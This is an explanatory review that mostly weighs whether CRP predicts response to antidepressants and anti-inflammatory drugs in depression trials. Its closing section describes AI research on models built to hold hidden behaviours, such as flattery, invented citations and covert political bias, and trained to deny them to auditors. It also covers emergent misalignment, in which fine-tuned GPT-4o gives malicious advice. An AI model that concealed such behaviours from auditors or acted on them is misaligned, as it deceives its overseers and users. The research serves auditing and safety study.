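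The two arms did equally well overall, and 41.5% of the patients reached remission. But Weiss reports that patients with CRP below 1 mg/L did better on escitalopram alone, while those with higher CRP did better on the combination. This pattern resembles GENDEP's. The researchers fixed the cut-off in advance, so they couldn't have picked it to produce this result.

The review *Personalized Antidepressant Selection and Pathway to Novel Treatments* presents both trials as evidence that CRP can help doctors choose between serotonergic and other antidepressants. A trial protocol from Emory (2022) cites them as showing that inflamed patients respond better to nortriptyline and bupropion than to escitalopram. In CO-MED, however, the patients on bupropion were also taking escitalopram. The trial can suggest that inflamed patients benefit from adding bupropion, but not that they should avoid escitalopram.

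The low-CRP result is harder to explain. If escitalopram suits patients with little inflammation, they should do about as well on escitalopram plus bupropion, unless bupropion interferes. The infliximab trial had a similarly puzzling result, with low-CRP patients doing better on placebo than on the drug. In CO-MED, only 14 low-CRP patients took escitalopram alone and 18 took the combination, so chance could easily have produced the difference. With so few patients, the interaction would have had to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant.

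CRP was one of several blood markers that researchers tested in CO-MED. Jha, Minhajuddin and colleagues (2017), in *Platelet-Derived Growth Factor as an Antidepressant Treatment Selection Biomarker*, found that higher levels of this growth factor also predicted better results with bupropion added. Further analyses looked at interleukin 17 and other cytokines. Testing so many markers makes a false positive more likely, but this is less of a concern for CRP because results from GENDEP had already suggested it as a marker.

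Studies that didn't compare drugs can test only part of the GENDEP result, and their findings conflict. *Effects of Antidepressant Treatment on Peripheral Biomarkers* describes a study in which higher CRP predicted a weaker response after two weeks among patients on fluoxetine or venlafaxine. The review of CRP as a biomarker describes another, in which higher CRP predicted less improvement in women but not in men. A study of sertraline in people with heart disease found no relationship with inflammation, but Uher points out that their average CRP was four times that of the GENDEP patients. In the simvastatin trial, a group of mostly inflamed patients improved by about 14 points after starting escitalopram. That is a large improvement for patients for whom the GENDEP result would have favored nortriptyline, though nobody knows how they would have done on it.

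In a September 2026 review, Baune still lists independent replication of GENDEP as a requirement and notes that CO-MED did not establish a threshold that doctors could use. No trial has repeated GENDEP's comparison of escitalopram with nortriptyline and reported whether it found the same CRP interaction.

### Omega-3 without a placebo group

In the Swedish omega-3 trial, 97 patients took capsules for eight weeks alongside their usual antidepressants. The investigators predicted that patients with CRP of at least 1 mg/L would respond better, and grouped patients by CRP before treatment. *Kynurenine pathway metabolites are increased in inflammatory depression* (2026) reports that 20 of the 54 patients with higher CRP (37.0%) responded on the HAM-D, compared with 4 of the 43 with lower CRP (9.3%).

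The gap of 28 percentage points has a standard error of about 8 points, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. But every patient took omega-3. The results could mean that omega-3 works mainly in inflamed patients, or that inflamed patients in this trial were going to improve more anyway. Here are two invented sets of placebo results, either of which could have accompanied the real ones:

| | Response on omega-3 | Placebo, if CRP is predictive | Placebo, if CRP is only prognostic |
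|---|---|---|---|
| CRP at least 1 mg/L | 37% | 9% | 37% |
| CRP below 1 mg/L | 9% | 9% | 9% |

In the first case, omega-3 adds 28 percentage points for inflamed patients and has no effect on the others, while in the second it has no effect on either group.

Other trials make the second case less plausible, because inflamed patients usually improve less than others on standard treatment. In the infliximab trial, they also responded less often to placebo. The Swedish center that ran the omega-3 trial also tested a probiotic in patients with CRP of at least 1 mg/L. The probiotic did no better than placebo, and 18% of the patients taking it responded. If inflamed patients at this center respond to an ineffective supplement at about that rate, the 37% response rate on omega-3 looks good. But the probiotic trial measured response on a different scale and admitted only overweight patients.

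The 9% response rate in low-CRP patients is as striking as the high-CRP result, because it is well below the 24% response rate in the minocycline trial's placebo group. The low-CRP patients may have been unusually hard to treat, perhaps because they differed from the others in some way besides CRP. They were thinner on average, for example. A placebo group within each CRP stratum would have shown how much of the gap between the strata was due to omega-3.

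The blood chemistry doesn't settle the question either. Quinolinic acid, which can overstimulate NMDA receptors, was higher in inflamed patients than in the others. It fell significantly during omega-3 treatment, but not in patients taking the probiotic or in a comparison group that combined placebo patients with healthy volunteers. Each group was tested separately, so these results don't show that quinolinic acid fell more on omega-3 than on placebo. Patients whose levels fell further also responded better, but their levels could have fallen because they were recovering.

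### A general marker, or a match with particular drugs?

In their summary of anti-inflammatory drug trials, Worrell and colleagues say that CRP above 3 mg/L predicts response to minocycline and infliximab but not to celecoxib or simvastatin. They suggest that each drug, or each way of reducing inflammation, may need its own marker. This is biologically reasonable. Infliximab, celecoxib and simvastatin act on different targets, and none directly blocks IL-6, the main driver of CRP, so there's no strong reason to expect one protein to predict response to all three.

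But the trials don't yet show that the drugs differ in this respect. Comparing a significant interaction for one drug with a non-significant one for another is the same mistake as comparing separate tests in two subgroups. The correct test compares the two interactions directly. The interaction for infliximab was 1.23 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.54, and the standard error for simvastatin was about 0.33. Even if the simvastatin interaction were zero, the difference between the two drugs would have a p-value of about 0.05. That calculation assumes the infliximab estimate is accurate, but it is probably exaggerated.

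Minocycline's own trials also disagree, which makes it an awkward example for the idea that results depend on the drug. The positive result comes from six patients on minocycline with CRP of at least 3 mg/L, in a trial that enrolled only people with raised CRP. The much larger German trial had a null result, but its cut-off was too low to test the same claim. Baune similarly argues that, across the field, a cut-off found for one drug and purpose can't be carried over to another.

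The results fit less well with the idea that raised CRP marks a general need for anti-inflammatory treatment. If it did, simvastatin should have helped, but it reduced inflammation in a mostly inflamed group without improving mood. The idea also doesn't explain why CRP should help in choosing between escitalopram and nortriptyline, unless nortriptyline works by reducing inflammation. The results fit better with the idea that CRP predicts response only to certain drugs, though most of the support for this comes from GENDEP. Baune concludes that doctors shouldn't yet choose either antidepressants or anti-inflammatory drugs on the basis of CRP alone. If a doctor wanted to act on a CRP of 4 mg/L, the trials that enrolled patients at all levels of inflammation would support prescribing nortriptyline instead of escitalopram more than they would support adding any anti-inflammatory drug.

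## Trials that enrolled only patients with raised inflammation

The 2013 infliximab trial and the German minocycline trial each had only about 30 patients with CRP above 3 mg/L, too few to show reliably whether the drug helped them. Other investigators selected patients for inflammation from the start. This enriched design can show whether a drug helps inflamed patients but not whether it helps other patients less. The table lists five placebo-controlled trials that used this design, at least in part.

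| Drug | Who could enroll | Patients randomized | Main outcome | Result against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirukumab | Depressed despite an antidepressant, CRP at least 3 mg/L, plus a later group below 3 mg/L | 193 (86 in the main analysis) | HAM-D at week 12 | 0.8 points better, not significant |
| Tocilizumab | Depressed despite an antidepressant, CRP at least 3 mg/L on two tests | 30 | Somatic symptoms on the BDI-II at day 14 | 0.12 points better, not significant |
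| Infliximab | Bipolar depression, with CRP of at least 5 mg/L or one of several other conditions | 60 | MADRS over 12 weeks | No significant difference at week 12 |
| Infliximab | Depressed and unmedicated, CRP above 3 mg/L | 42 | Choices in an effort task at week 2 | More willing to make large efforts (p = 0.033) |
| Minocycline | Depressed despite an antidepressant, CRP at least 1 mg/L | 44 | HAM-D at week 4 | 2.7 points better, not significant |

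Four of the five trials used a depression score as their main outcome, and the drug did not significantly beat placebo at the end of any of those four. Most were small enough to have missed a useful benefit.

### Two ways to block interleukin 6

The genetic evidence suggests that IL-6, rather than CRP, may cause depression, so IL-6 is a natural target. The antibody sirukumab binds IL-6 itself, while tocilizumab blocks the receptor through which IL-6 acts on cells.

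The drug company Janssen tested sirukumab in 193 patients, about half of them in Russia. They stayed on their antidepressants and had injections of sirukumab or placebo on days 1, 28 and 56. The results are in the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Double-blind, Placebo-controlled, Multicenter Study of Sirukumab as Adjunctive Treatment* (2019). The main analysis covered 86 patients whose CRP was at least 3 mg/L both at screening and at the start of treatment. By week 12 their HAM-D scores had fallen by 11.4 points on sirukumab and 10.6 on placebo, a difference of −0.8. (In this trial and the tocilizumab trial, a negative difference favors the drug.)

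Janssen reported a 75% confidence interval of −2.77 to 1.1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.31. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error of 1.67, runs from about −4.1 to 2.5. A benefit much larger than 4 points (half a standard deviation) is unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out the 3-point advantage of a typical antidepressant. The response and remission rates don't suggest such an advantage. About a third of patients in each arm responded, and remission was slightly more common on placebo (19%, against 16% on the drug).

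The most encouraging result was for anhedonia. On a 14-item pleasure scale, patients on sirukumab improved by 8.9 points and those on placebo by 5.9, and the sirukumab arm was ahead at every visit. The register gives no significance test, but its standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.04. This isn't strong evidence, because Janssen measured several secondary outcomes at up to six visits each. Janssen also scored the same questionnaire in a simpler way, which raises the p-value to about 0.07. Some patients may also have guessed their treatment, since 11 of the 94 on sirukumab had redness at the injection site and nobody on placebo did.

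Janssen changed the trial in February 2016 to add 50 patients with CRP below 3 mg/L and study how CRP relates to response. This made sirukumab the only drug in the table with a planned low-CRP comparison group, but the EU Clinical Trials Register contains no efficacy results for these patients. If Janssen enrolled all 50, a comparison with the 86 high-CRP patients would have had about a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 standard deviations. That chance is low, but no lower than in most of the trials that researchers cite on this question.

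The enrollment figures also suggest that CRP is an unstable criterion for selecting patients. Of the 193 patients, 50 had low CRP and only 94 appear in any of the high-CRP analyses. About 49 others are missing from those analyses, probably in most cases because their CRP dropped below 3 mg/L between screening and the first injection. That would be about a third of the patients Janssen admitted for high CRP.

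The Insight study, which tested tocilizumab, dealt with this problem by requiring two high readings. Foley, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Interleukin 6 as a Treatment Target for Depression*, report that of 30 patients in Cambridge and Bristol, 29 received a single infusion of tocilizumab or salt water and one dropped out beforehand. The main outcome was the score for somatic symptoms, such as fatigue and poor appetite, which runs from 0 to 21. After two weeks the groups differed by −0.12 points (95% confidence interval −2.51 to 2.28), essentially no difference.

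The investigators had said in advance that the trial was too small to establish efficacy, and they concentrated on the pattern of results over four weeks. At day 28, the adjusted difference in total BDI-II score was −0.87 points (−7.35 to 5.60). The difference in how scores changed from the first follow-up, at day 7, to the last was −3.71 (−8.72 to 1.31), which Foley and colleagues describe as greater stepwise improvement on tocilizumab. If the two analyses are comparable, patients on tocilizumab must have been almost 3 points worse than the comparison group at day 7, and most of their extra improvement after that would have been catching up.

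### Does tocilizumab work better at higher CRP?

Foley and colleagues also estimated the change over time in patients above three CRP cut-offs.

| Baseline CRP | Difference in total BDI-II score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 mg/L | −3.71 | −9.17 to 1.76 |
| At least 5 mg/L | −4.99 | −10.73 to 0.74 |
| At least 7 mg/L | −6.90 | −14.18 to 0.38 |

This looks like a dose-response relationship, in which more inflammation brings more benefit. But the three groups overlap. The 3 mg/L row covers essentially the whole trial, and a patient with a CRP of 12 mg/L counts in every row. The useful comparison is between patients above and below 7 mg/L, which can be worked out roughly from the published intervals. Their widths imply that patients at or above 7 mg/L supplied about 56% of the statistical information. For the whole trial to average −3.71, the estimate for the remaining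 patients has to be about +0.4:

0.56 × (−6.90) + 0.44 × 0.4 ≈ −3.7

The two groups therefore differ by about 7.3 points, with a standard error of about 5.6 and a p-value of about 0.19. The inflammation theory predicts a difference in this direction, but one this large could easily have arisen by chance.

IL-6 showed no such pattern, even though tocilizumab blocks its receptor. Foley and colleagues suggest that CRP may predict response better than a marker specific to the drug. Similarly, in the 2013 trial, patients who responded to infliximab had started with higher TNF than those who didn't, but the drug's advantage over placebo varied significantly with CRP and not with TNF. One explanation is that a single IL-6 reading is a poor measure of how active IL-6 has been over the past weeks, and CRP may summarize that activity better. In the Insight study, the two markers correlated at only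 0.42. But the lack of a pattern for IL-6 is weak evidence because the study had only 29 patients, and the investigators didn't test whether CRP predicted response better than IL-6 did.

The results for fatigue are harder to reconcile with the theory. Fatigue improved more than any other measure on tocilizumab (−4.69 points on a scale from 20 to 100, interval −9.63 to 0.25), and it is the symptom that researchers most consistently link to inflammation. Yet the improvement was unrelated to CRP or IL-6. If tocilizumab relieved fatigue by reducing inflammation, the most inflamed patients should have gained most. Such a relationship may have been harder to detect because everyone in the trial was inflamed, so CRP varied less.

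The two IL-6 drugs also seemed to improve different symptoms. Sirukumab seemed to help with anhedonia, with little difference in fatigue, while tocilizumab seemed to help with fatigue but not anhedonia. Both drugs block the same pathway, so at least some of these differences are probably noise.

Mean CRP in the Insight study was about 9.6 mg/L, far above the entry threshold. Foley and colleagues conclude that testing twice matters more than the choice of cut-off. Repeat testing removes people whose CRP was high because of a cold, but it also produced a group much more inflamed than the typical depressed patient with raised CRP. The results therefore provide little evidence about patients with a steady CRP of 4 mg/L.

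Foley and colleagues write that the trial supports IL-6 as a treatment target, and also that its results are compatible with anything from no effect to a clinically important one. The data support only the second statement. Foley and colleagues call for a larger and longer trial with repeated doses. The sirukumab trial was close to this, with three times as many patients in its main analysis, three doses and 12 weeks of treatment. Its main result was a difference of 0.8 points. Blocking the receptor might work better than binding IL-6 itself, but the sirukumab result should lower expectations for the next trial.

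### Infliximab in bipolar depression

Raison and colleagues concluded in 2013 that blocking TNF might help depressed patients with high inflammation. The first attempt to build on this was in bipolar disorder. *Efficacy of Adjunctive Infliximab vs Placebo in the Treatment of Adults* (McIntyre, Subramaniapillai and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 60 patients in Canada and the United States, 29 on infliximab and 31 on placebo. Patients had infusions at the start and at weeks 2 and 6, as in the 2013 trial.

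The trial was a weak test of the 2013 finding because of how it selected patients. Center for Biosimilars' *Inflammation Theory in Depression Still Elusive as Infliximab Trial Poses New Questions* lists the entry criteria. A CRP of at least 5 mg/L was enough, but so was any one of these:

- obesity together with high triglycerides, low HDL cholesterol or high blood pressure
- diabetes
- inflammatory bowel disease or a rheumatologic disorder
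- smoking at least half a pack of cigarettes a day
- migraine

A thin smoker with a CRP of 0.5 mg/L could therefore enroll. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Efficacy of Adjunctive Infliximab vs Placebo in the Treatment of Adults* (2019), the investigators used such broad criteria because they needed to recruit enough patients. If infliximab does worse than placebo at low CRP, as the 2013 results suggested, admitting such patients would have hidden a benefit in the others.

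MADRS scores followed somewhat different courses in the two arms (p = 0.04), but did not differ significantly at week 12. The relative risk was 1.09, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.50, where 1 means no difference. Infliximab reduced anhedonia at week 6, but the advantage was gone by week 12. The effect may have worn off, since the last infusion was at week 6, or the week 6 result may have been a false positive.

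McIntyre and colleagues also asked patients about abuse and neglect in childhood, using a 28-item questionnaire. Patients who reported physical abuse improved more on infliximab than on placebo (p = 0.02 for the interaction) and responded more often (p = 0.04). Childhood trauma is associated with inflammation in adults, which gives some reason to expect this result. But the questionnaire measures five kinds of mistreatment, and five independent tests would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. McIntyre and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis and say a later trial could find the opposite.

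In *Biomarker-Guided Anti-inflammatory Therapies*, an editorial published with the trial, Berk, Walker and Nierenberg (2019) described the theory that a patient's level of a biomarker should affect the chance of responding to a drug that acts on it. According to Center for Biosimilars, they concluded that the trial did not support this theory for infliximab. They also warned against relying on the childhood-abuse result, because a trial this small can detect only moderate to large effects and most treatments for depression have small ones. By the formula used earlier, a trial of 60 patients has 80% power only for effects of about 0.72 standard deviations or larger.

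That criticism also weakens the null result, because the trial was too small to confirm or rule out a modest benefit, and it didn't restrict entry to patients with high CRP. The editorial was right that the trial didn't support the theory, but it isn't good evidence against the theory either.

### Infliximab and the willingness to make an effort

If inflammation makes people less willing to work for rewards, reducing it should make them more willing. Treadway, Etuk and colleagues tested this at Emory University in *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia* (2024). They recruited 42 depressed patients with CRP above 3 mg/L who were taking no psychiatric medication, and gave each patient a single infusion of infliximab or saline.

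Before the infusion and two weeks after it, patients made a series of choices in a brain scanner. One option always paid $1 and required no effort. The other paid between $1 and $5.75 but required rapid button presses, at 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the most the patient could manage. Patients did the button pressing after leaving the scanner. Someone who chooses the easy $1 over $3 for maximum effort is giving up $2 to avoid that effort. The researchers fitted a model to each patient's choices to estimate how steeply effort reduced the value of a reward, which they call effort discounting.

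After two weeks, patients on infliximab accepted more of the choices that required 80% or 100% effort than patients on placebo did (p = 0.033). The effect was small. At the highest level of effort, acceptance rose by 0.30 standard deviations on infliximab and fell by 0.33 on placebo, so about half of the gap came from placebo patients becoming less willing. Effort discounting also fell on infliximab relative to placebo (one-tailed p = 0.028). The researchers had preregistered the one-tailed test, but the more usual two-tailed test would give p = 0.056.

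Patients' own reports don't clearly agree with their choices. None of the three registered self-report measures of anhedonia improved significantly more on infliximab than on placebo. On a scale of reduced motivation, only the infliximab group improved significantly, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Treadway and colleagues suggest that a single dose may have changed behavior before patients noticed any change in themselves. Or a small shift in choices about button presses may make no noticeable difference to a person's life.

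The trial had other weaknesses. The researchers had planned to enroll 80 patients but stopped recruiting when the COVID-19 pandemic began, because infliximab suppresses the immune system. Only 38 patients provided usable data on choices. The two-week result was also a secondary behavioral endpoint in the trial's plan, and the researchers chose to report it because it was closest in time to the second brain scan.

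Blood tests and scans offer some support for the proposed mechanism. Patients with a larger fall in soluble TNF receptor 2, an indicator of TNF activity, became more willing to make the maximum effort. They also showed changes in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps weigh effort against reward. These are correlations between changes, so randomization doesn't rule out confounding. Average activity in the brain regions the researchers had chosen beforehand did not differ between the infliximab and placebo groups. An exploratory analysis of activity patterns in the ventral striatum distinguished the two groups moderately well.

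The trial provides limited evidence that blocking TNF makes inflamed patients more willing to work for rewards. It can't show that CRP predicts this effect, because it enrolled only patients with CRP above 3 mg/L. Infliximab might have had the same effect on patients with CRP of 0.5 mg/L. Worrell and colleagues cite the journal version of this trial when they state that CRP above 3 mg/L predicts response to 12 weeks of infliximab, but the trial can't support that statement, because it tested only a single dose and had no patients with lower CRP for comparison.

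### Six patients on minocycline

Nettis, Lombardo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmentation therapy with minocycline in treatment-resistant depression patients with low-grade peripheral inflammation*, enrolled patients in London with CRP of at least 1 mg/L, a threshold low enough to allow a comparison by CRP level. They randomized 44 patients and analyzed the 39 who completed four weeks of treatment. HAM-D scores fell by 5.6 points on minocycline and 2.9 on placebo, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). So few patients improved by half that the researchers instead counted improvements of at least a quarter, which 44% of patients achieved on minocycline and 43% on placebo.

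They then divided the patients at 3 mg/L.

| Baseline CRP | Minocycline: patients | Minocycline: fall in HAM-D | Placebo: patients | Placebo: fall in HAM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 mg/L | 6 | 12.0 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Below 3 mg/L | 12 | 2.4 | 9 | 2.1 |

The interaction is (12.0 − 3.5) − (2.4 − 2.1) = 8.2 points. Nettis and colleagues compared the four groups but didn't test the interaction. Their published means and standard deviations give it a p-value between about 0.006 and 0.03, depending on whether one assumes that scores vary equally in all four groups. On its face this is stronger evidence than most subgroup findings in the field, and the investigators used a conventional cut-off, 3 mg/L, rather than deriving one from their own results.

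The trouble is that the inflamed patients on minocycline were much more depressed to begin with. Their mean HAM-D score was 21.5, compared with 16.1 for the inflamed patients on placebo. After four weeks the means were 9.5 and 12.6. The 8.5-point difference in improvement can therefore be split into two parts:

8.5 = (21.5 − 16.1) + (12.6 − 9.5) = 5.4 + 3.1

Nearly two thirds of the apparent benefit is the gap between the groups' scores before treatment. Unusually high starting scores tend to fall further, partly because they have more room to fall and partly because extreme scores are often temporary. A fair estimate of minocycline's benefit in these patients is between 3.1 and 8.5 points. The lower figure, which is the difference in final scores, is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

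Other measures are also less impressive. Among patients with raised inflammation, five of the six on minocycline improved by at least a quarter, compared with seven of the 12 on placebo. Across the whole trial, patients' ratings of their own depression on the BDI-II improved by almost the same amount in both arms.

Nettis and colleagues report that a CRP cutoff of 2.8 mg/L best separated patients who improved on minocycline from those who did not. They derived this cutoff from the minocycline arm alone, so it can't distinguish patients who improved because of the drug from those who would have improved without it.

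It's also unclear that minocycline worked by reducing inflammation. CRP barely changed on minocycline, from 3.1 to 3.3 mg/L. Of the markers the team measured, only the cytokine interferon-gamma changed significantly more on minocycline than on placebo, and that change was unrelated to any change in symptoms. Minocycline may act on microglia in the brain without affecting CRP in the blood. If so, a high CRP would have to predict response to a drug that doesn't lower it. In the simvastatin trial, the drug lowered CRP but had no benefit to mood.

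### Pooling inflamed patients from many trials

Researchers often combine trials this small. *Effect of Anti-Inflammatory Treatment on Depressive Symptom Severity and Anhedonia* (Mac Giollabhui, Madison and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from depressed patients with CRP of at least 2 mg/L in 11 randomized trials. Some of these trials enrolled only inflamed patients, while others enrolled more widely but measured CRP, so the researchers could pick out the inflamed patients afterwards. Mass General Brigham's interview with the lead author, *A Subset of Patients with Depression Could Benefit from Anti-Inflammatory Treatment*, puts the total at up to 321 patients.

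| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (effect size) | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.64 |
| Anhedonia (effect size) | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Response (relative risk) | 1.28 | 0.997 to 1.64 |
| Remission (relative risk) | 1.18 | 0.71 to 1.95 |

An effect size of 0.35 is nearly 3 HAM-D points if the standard deviation is 8, which is about the benefit of an ordinary antidepressant. The results for response and remission are consistent with an effect of this size. If 30% of patients respond on placebo, a relative risk of 1.28 means 38% respond on the drug. The interval for response only just includes 1, so a gain of that size is plausible but unproven.

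This is the best evidence so far that anti-inflammatory drugs help inflamed patients, but it is fragile. The interval for depressive symptoms almost reaches zero, and the trials averaged about 29 patients each. In statin research, small trials found benefits that larger ones didn't confirm. Selective reporting is also a risk if investigators are more likely to publish results for inflamed patients when those results are good. Mac Giollabhui and colleagues planned their analysis in advance, which limits their freedom to pick results but can't correct for results that others never published. They found no sign that the benefit varied with the treatment or the kind of patient, though 11 small trials would rarely reveal such differences.

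The 2 mg/L cut-off is hard to reconcile with the infliximab trial that made CRP prominent. In that trial, the estimated effect favored placebo at CRP levels below 5 mg/L, including those between 2 and 5 mg/L. If patients with CRP of 2 mg/L or higher benefit on average, either the switch at 5 mg/L was due to chance in a small trial or infliximab differs from the other drugs.

Mac Giollabhui and colleagues conclude that ignoring patients' inflammatory status may help explain why earlier trials gave mixed results. In the interview with Mass General Brigham, the lead author says that anti-inflammatory medication "won't be very helpful" for someone with no inflammation. He presents this as the hypothesis behind the study, but the analysis can't test it because it covers only patients with raised inflammation. The estimated effect in those patients would be 0.35 whether the drugs worked equally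 well in patients with CRP below 2 mg/L, did nothing for them, or harmed them. In the first case doctors could prescribe the drugs without a blood test, but in the other two the test would be essential.

The null results of trials that enrolled patients at all levels of inflammation can't reliably fill the gap. Those trials used different drugs, doses and kinds of patient, so CRP isn't the only possible reason for the difference. The simvastatin trial found no benefit even though two thirds of its patients were inflamed. A sound comparison needs high-CRP and low-CRP patients from the same trials, with a placebo group for each. With 321 patients in each CRP group, and a true effect of 0.35 at high CRP and zero at low CRP, this comparison would have about a 60% chance of finding a significant interaction.

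### Combining individual patients' records

A project called ASPIRE (Advanced Stratification of People with Depression Based on Inflammation), funded by the Wellcome charity, aims to make this comparison possible. Worrell and colleagues, who run it, plan to gather individual patients' records from completed and ongoing trials and remeasure immune markers by a common method. In October 2025 they reported that they had spent the first year agreeing on procedures and were ready to start combining the data.

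With individual patient records instead of published averages, researchers can apply one CRP cut-off to every trial or use CRP as a continuous measure. They can adjust for how depressed each patient was at the start, which would help settle how much of the London minocycline result was due to the imbalance in starting severity. They can also include unpublished results from low-CRP patients. Most importantly, they can estimate the interaction within each trial and then average the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. Each patient on a drug is then compared only with placebo patients from the same trial, so the comparison remains randomized.

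The potential gain in precision is large. The table gives rough standard errors for the interaction at a CRP cutoff of 3 mg/L in six trials that had patients above and below it. These estimates are based on an assumed even split by CRP in the celecoxib trial and an assumed 50 low-CRP patients in the sirukumab trial.

| Trial | High-CRP patients | Low-CRP patients | Standard error of the interaction |
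|---|---|---|---|
| Infliximab (2013) | 27 | 33 | 0.52 |
| Minocycline, Germany | About 30 | About 138 | 0.40 |
| Minocycline, London | 18 | 21 | 0.67 |
| Celecoxib | About 60 | About 60 | 0.37 |
| Simvastatin | 102 | 55 | 0.33 |
| Sirukumab | 86 | About 50 | 0.36 |

None of these trials has much more than a 30% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 standard deviations by itself. The combined standard error is

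1 ÷ √(1/0.52² + 1/0.40² + 1/0.67² + 1/0.37² + 1/0.33² + 1/0.36²) ≈ 0.17

which gives about an 85% chance. The tocilizumab trial and the infliximab trial on motivation add little to this comparison, because they deliberately left out patients with low CRP. They can only help to show whether the benefit keeps growing as CRP rises above 3 mg/L.

ASPIRE also plans to use machine learning to build an algorithm that predicts response to anti-inflammatory drugs from several features. To be useful, the algorithm has to predict the difference in response between drug and placebo, and the team would need to test it on trials not used to build it.

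If each drug needs its own marker, averaging over all the drugs would dilute the interaction. The team could avoid this by analyzing each drug separately, but the standard errors would then be those in the table's last column.

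## Experiments on AI models that behave alike for different internal reasons

In the depression trials, CRP is a proxy for a cause that investigators can't observe directly. AI researchers are better placed because they can read every number inside an open model, change some of them and run the model again on the same question. To learn whether a safety intervention's effect depends on the mechanism behind a behavior, they would need to find models that misbehave equally often, show that the mechanisms differ, and try the same intervention on each model. The closest experiments all lack at least one of these steps.

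Most of these experiments instead rely on a difference in training. Two models that learned a behavior from different data may still have formed the same mechanism, just as two people can catch the same infection in different places.

### Hidden behaviors planted in different ways

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, making up citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Some copies learned their behavior from sample conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each copy not to admit its behavior when asked, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

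The experiments tested ways of diagnosing these models, not repairing them. A second AI model chatted with each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which made the target model continue plain text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

That average gain of 22.5 percentage points is another case of dilution and describes few of the models well. Success rose from 40.2% to 86.6% among models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but no tool added more than 2.1 points among models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training.

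The effects of tools that read or alter a model's internal calculations come closer to cancelling out. The table gives the average change in success for five of these tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
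| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The four groups are the same size, so their changes average to within half a point of zero. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that looking inside a model makes no difference to an audit. The figures also average over different tools, one of which lowered the success rate to 22.3% across all the models.

The researchers trained the groups of models differently, but AuditBench doesn't show that the models' mechanisms differ too. A model trained on documents may simply repeat parts of them when a tool prompts it to continue plain text, whatever mechanism produces its behavior in conversation. Document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to confess. AuditBench also didn't ensure that the different versions showed each behavior equally strongly, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, and stronger behaviors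 are easier to find.

Szablewski and colleagues fixed that last problem by adjusting the training until models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. They trained 61 small models by seven methods, planting the false facts about cakes described earlier, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Nearly all the models showed the planted behavior at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. The success of four interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method, so differences in how strongly the models showed the behavior can't fully explain the variation.

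However, no training method consistently made models easy or hard to interpret. The ranking of methods changed with the planted behavior, the tool and the base model. Most consistently, models were harder to interpret when researchers mixed the behavior into the original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and much harder when the models learned it by imitating another model organism's answers. Training history therefore has the same weakness as a CRP cut-off, since a result for one tool and one behavior may not apply to another.

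It's also unclear what such differences in readability mean. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases, and found that training on pairs of better and worse answers left a model closer to its original state than training on examples alone. Some models may be easier to read because training changed them more, even though the same mechanism produces the behavior in each.

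*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which the treatment changed behavior instead of detecting it. Researchers took two models that had learned a safe behavior, one of which had gone through an extra stage of training before its fine-tuning, and trained both further on the same harmless, unrelated examples. The safe behavior eroded in both, but much less in the model with the extra stage. Averaging the two results would suggest moderate erosion, which neither model showed. The researchers call their results suggestive, and again only the training history is known to differ.

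### One persona behind many misaligned models?

Emergent misalignment offers a better test of whether different training leads to different mechanisms. It occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Many datasets cause it, so researchers can compare the internals of models that behave similarly after training on different data.

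In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank.

The researchers then looked for what had changed inside:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Theirs had 2.1 million.
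2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see whether it caused misalignment.
4. They also weakened the most promising features in the misaligned copies, to see whether that removed it.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and the increase in its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones without error. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the copies.

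One intervention helped across a group of models that shared a base model but were trained on different data. This is good evidence that each dataset does not need its own intervention. The average effect across these models would have been a fair estimate of the effect on each one.

The search favored shared features, because the researchers ranked features by their average increase over nine misaligned models. But they report that any one of the nine was enough to find the most relevant features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this bias more directly by identifying the persona before training any misaligned model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the result to four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62%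 of the time and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

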